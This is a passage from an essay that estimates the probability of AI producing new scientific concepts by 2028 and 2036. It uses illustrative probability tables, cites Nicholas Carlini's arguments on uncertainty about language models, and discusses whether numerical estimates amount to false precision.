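|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22% | 29% | 54% |
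| 10% | 27% | 33% | 57% |
| 40% | 50% | 54% | 69% |

The bottom row is hard to defend for this version, given what Collins and Thorne concede about speech. The right-hand column relies entirely on claims from decades when progress was slower. The cells between 22% and 33% are therefore more plausible, but a reader who expects progress to slow sharply has a reason to favor cells further right.

It also helps to write down in advance which findings would change the estimate. These are illustrative figures for the 2036 version, starting from 33%:

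| Finding | Its chance if the claim holds | Its chance if the claim fails | The 33% becomes | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, new models match people on 20 unpublished puzzles like the apocalypse one | 60% | 80% | 27% | 50% |
| By the end of 2027, models in a repeat of the scientists' survey propose null hypotheses unprompted | 70% | 85% | 29% | 50% |
| By the end of 2027, AI proves another famous conjecture | 95% | 97% | 33% | 46% |
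| By the end of 2030, a research group adopts a concept from a system that attends its meetings | 10% | 50% | 9% | 48% |

Another famous proof would hardly matter, because both sides expect one. The research group would be the most informative, since it tests what Collins says models lack. The first two findings overlap, so a reader shouldn't apply both in full. A refuting result from a system with tools would settle the second and third versions, but not the first.

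### How wide should the margins be?

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini argued in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025) that nearly everybody was too sure about language models. He wrote that he would not be surprised if models surpassed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they only became somewhat better and cheaper. He thought an outcome between these two was more likely than either.

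One of Carlini's reasons was his own record. Until about 2021, he thought of language models as toys and was sure that predicting the next word would never yield more than a few coherent paragraphs. He also pointed out that physical laws explain why a hot-air balloon can't reach the Moon, but no such law underlies the limits people propose for language models. On the other side, he described how NASA's share of the US federal budget grew about fortyfold in seven years and then halved within another five, so someone extrapolating from the 1960s would have expected a base on the Moon. He suspected that something would eventually stop language models too, but had no idea what.

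He listed four limits that people might propose and thought three were already partly wrong. The fourth was that models can't generate new knowledge. He called this perhaps the last barrier but found it very hard to state formally, because most new ideas apply old ones to a different problem. Collins's version is more precise because it concerns new concepts in fields that haven't settled what counts as data.

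Carlini's case supports a wide range for 2036, but not a 50% probability for every claim. The 2028 version is likely to hold even if progress is fast, because models would have to achieve a lot in a short time to refute it. The range should also narrow as evidence comes in, and the proofs of 2026, which came after he wrote, have made an early plateau much less plausible. Carlini urged sceptics to commit in advance to a specific limit. He offered a test in which a sceptic would try to write a set of simple problems that no model could solve in the near future, and despite his uncertainty he gave the models a 70% chance of winning.

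### Is this false precision?

Critics can say that every input above was a guess, so the product is only a guess too. A figure of 33% looks like a measurement, and people may quote it without the word "illustrative". The tables also leave out anything nobody considered when making them, such as a ban on the research or judges who never agree.

Defenders reply that verbal estimates rest on the same guesses but hide them. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind. They had all agreed to the phrase, but their answers ran from 20% to 80%. A funder who turns down a project because AI is "unlikely" to do frontier science has also acted on some probability, even if no one wrote it down.

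The critics are right that the digits are too precise. The inputs aren't precise enough to justify choosing 33% over 36%, so "about a third, and possibly anywhere from a fifth to two thirds" is a fairer way to report the 2036 estimate. A range can also show which bets someone would refuse. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who would bet on an event at 1%, bet against it at 10%, and refuse both bets in between. For a single forced bet, only the central figure matters, but the range shows how far the estimate could move if the reader learned more about the inputs.

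Numbers also make a disagreement easier to locate. Suppose Collins thought his argument 80% likely to cover every system built on a language model. With the other inputs unchanged, the 2036 figure would be 81% instead of 33%. He and a reader who prefers 33% could leave aside the base rates and discuss whether a machine that spends years in a research group's meetings would still lack what its human members have. If they had said only "likely" and "unlikely", they might have argued about the base rates instead.
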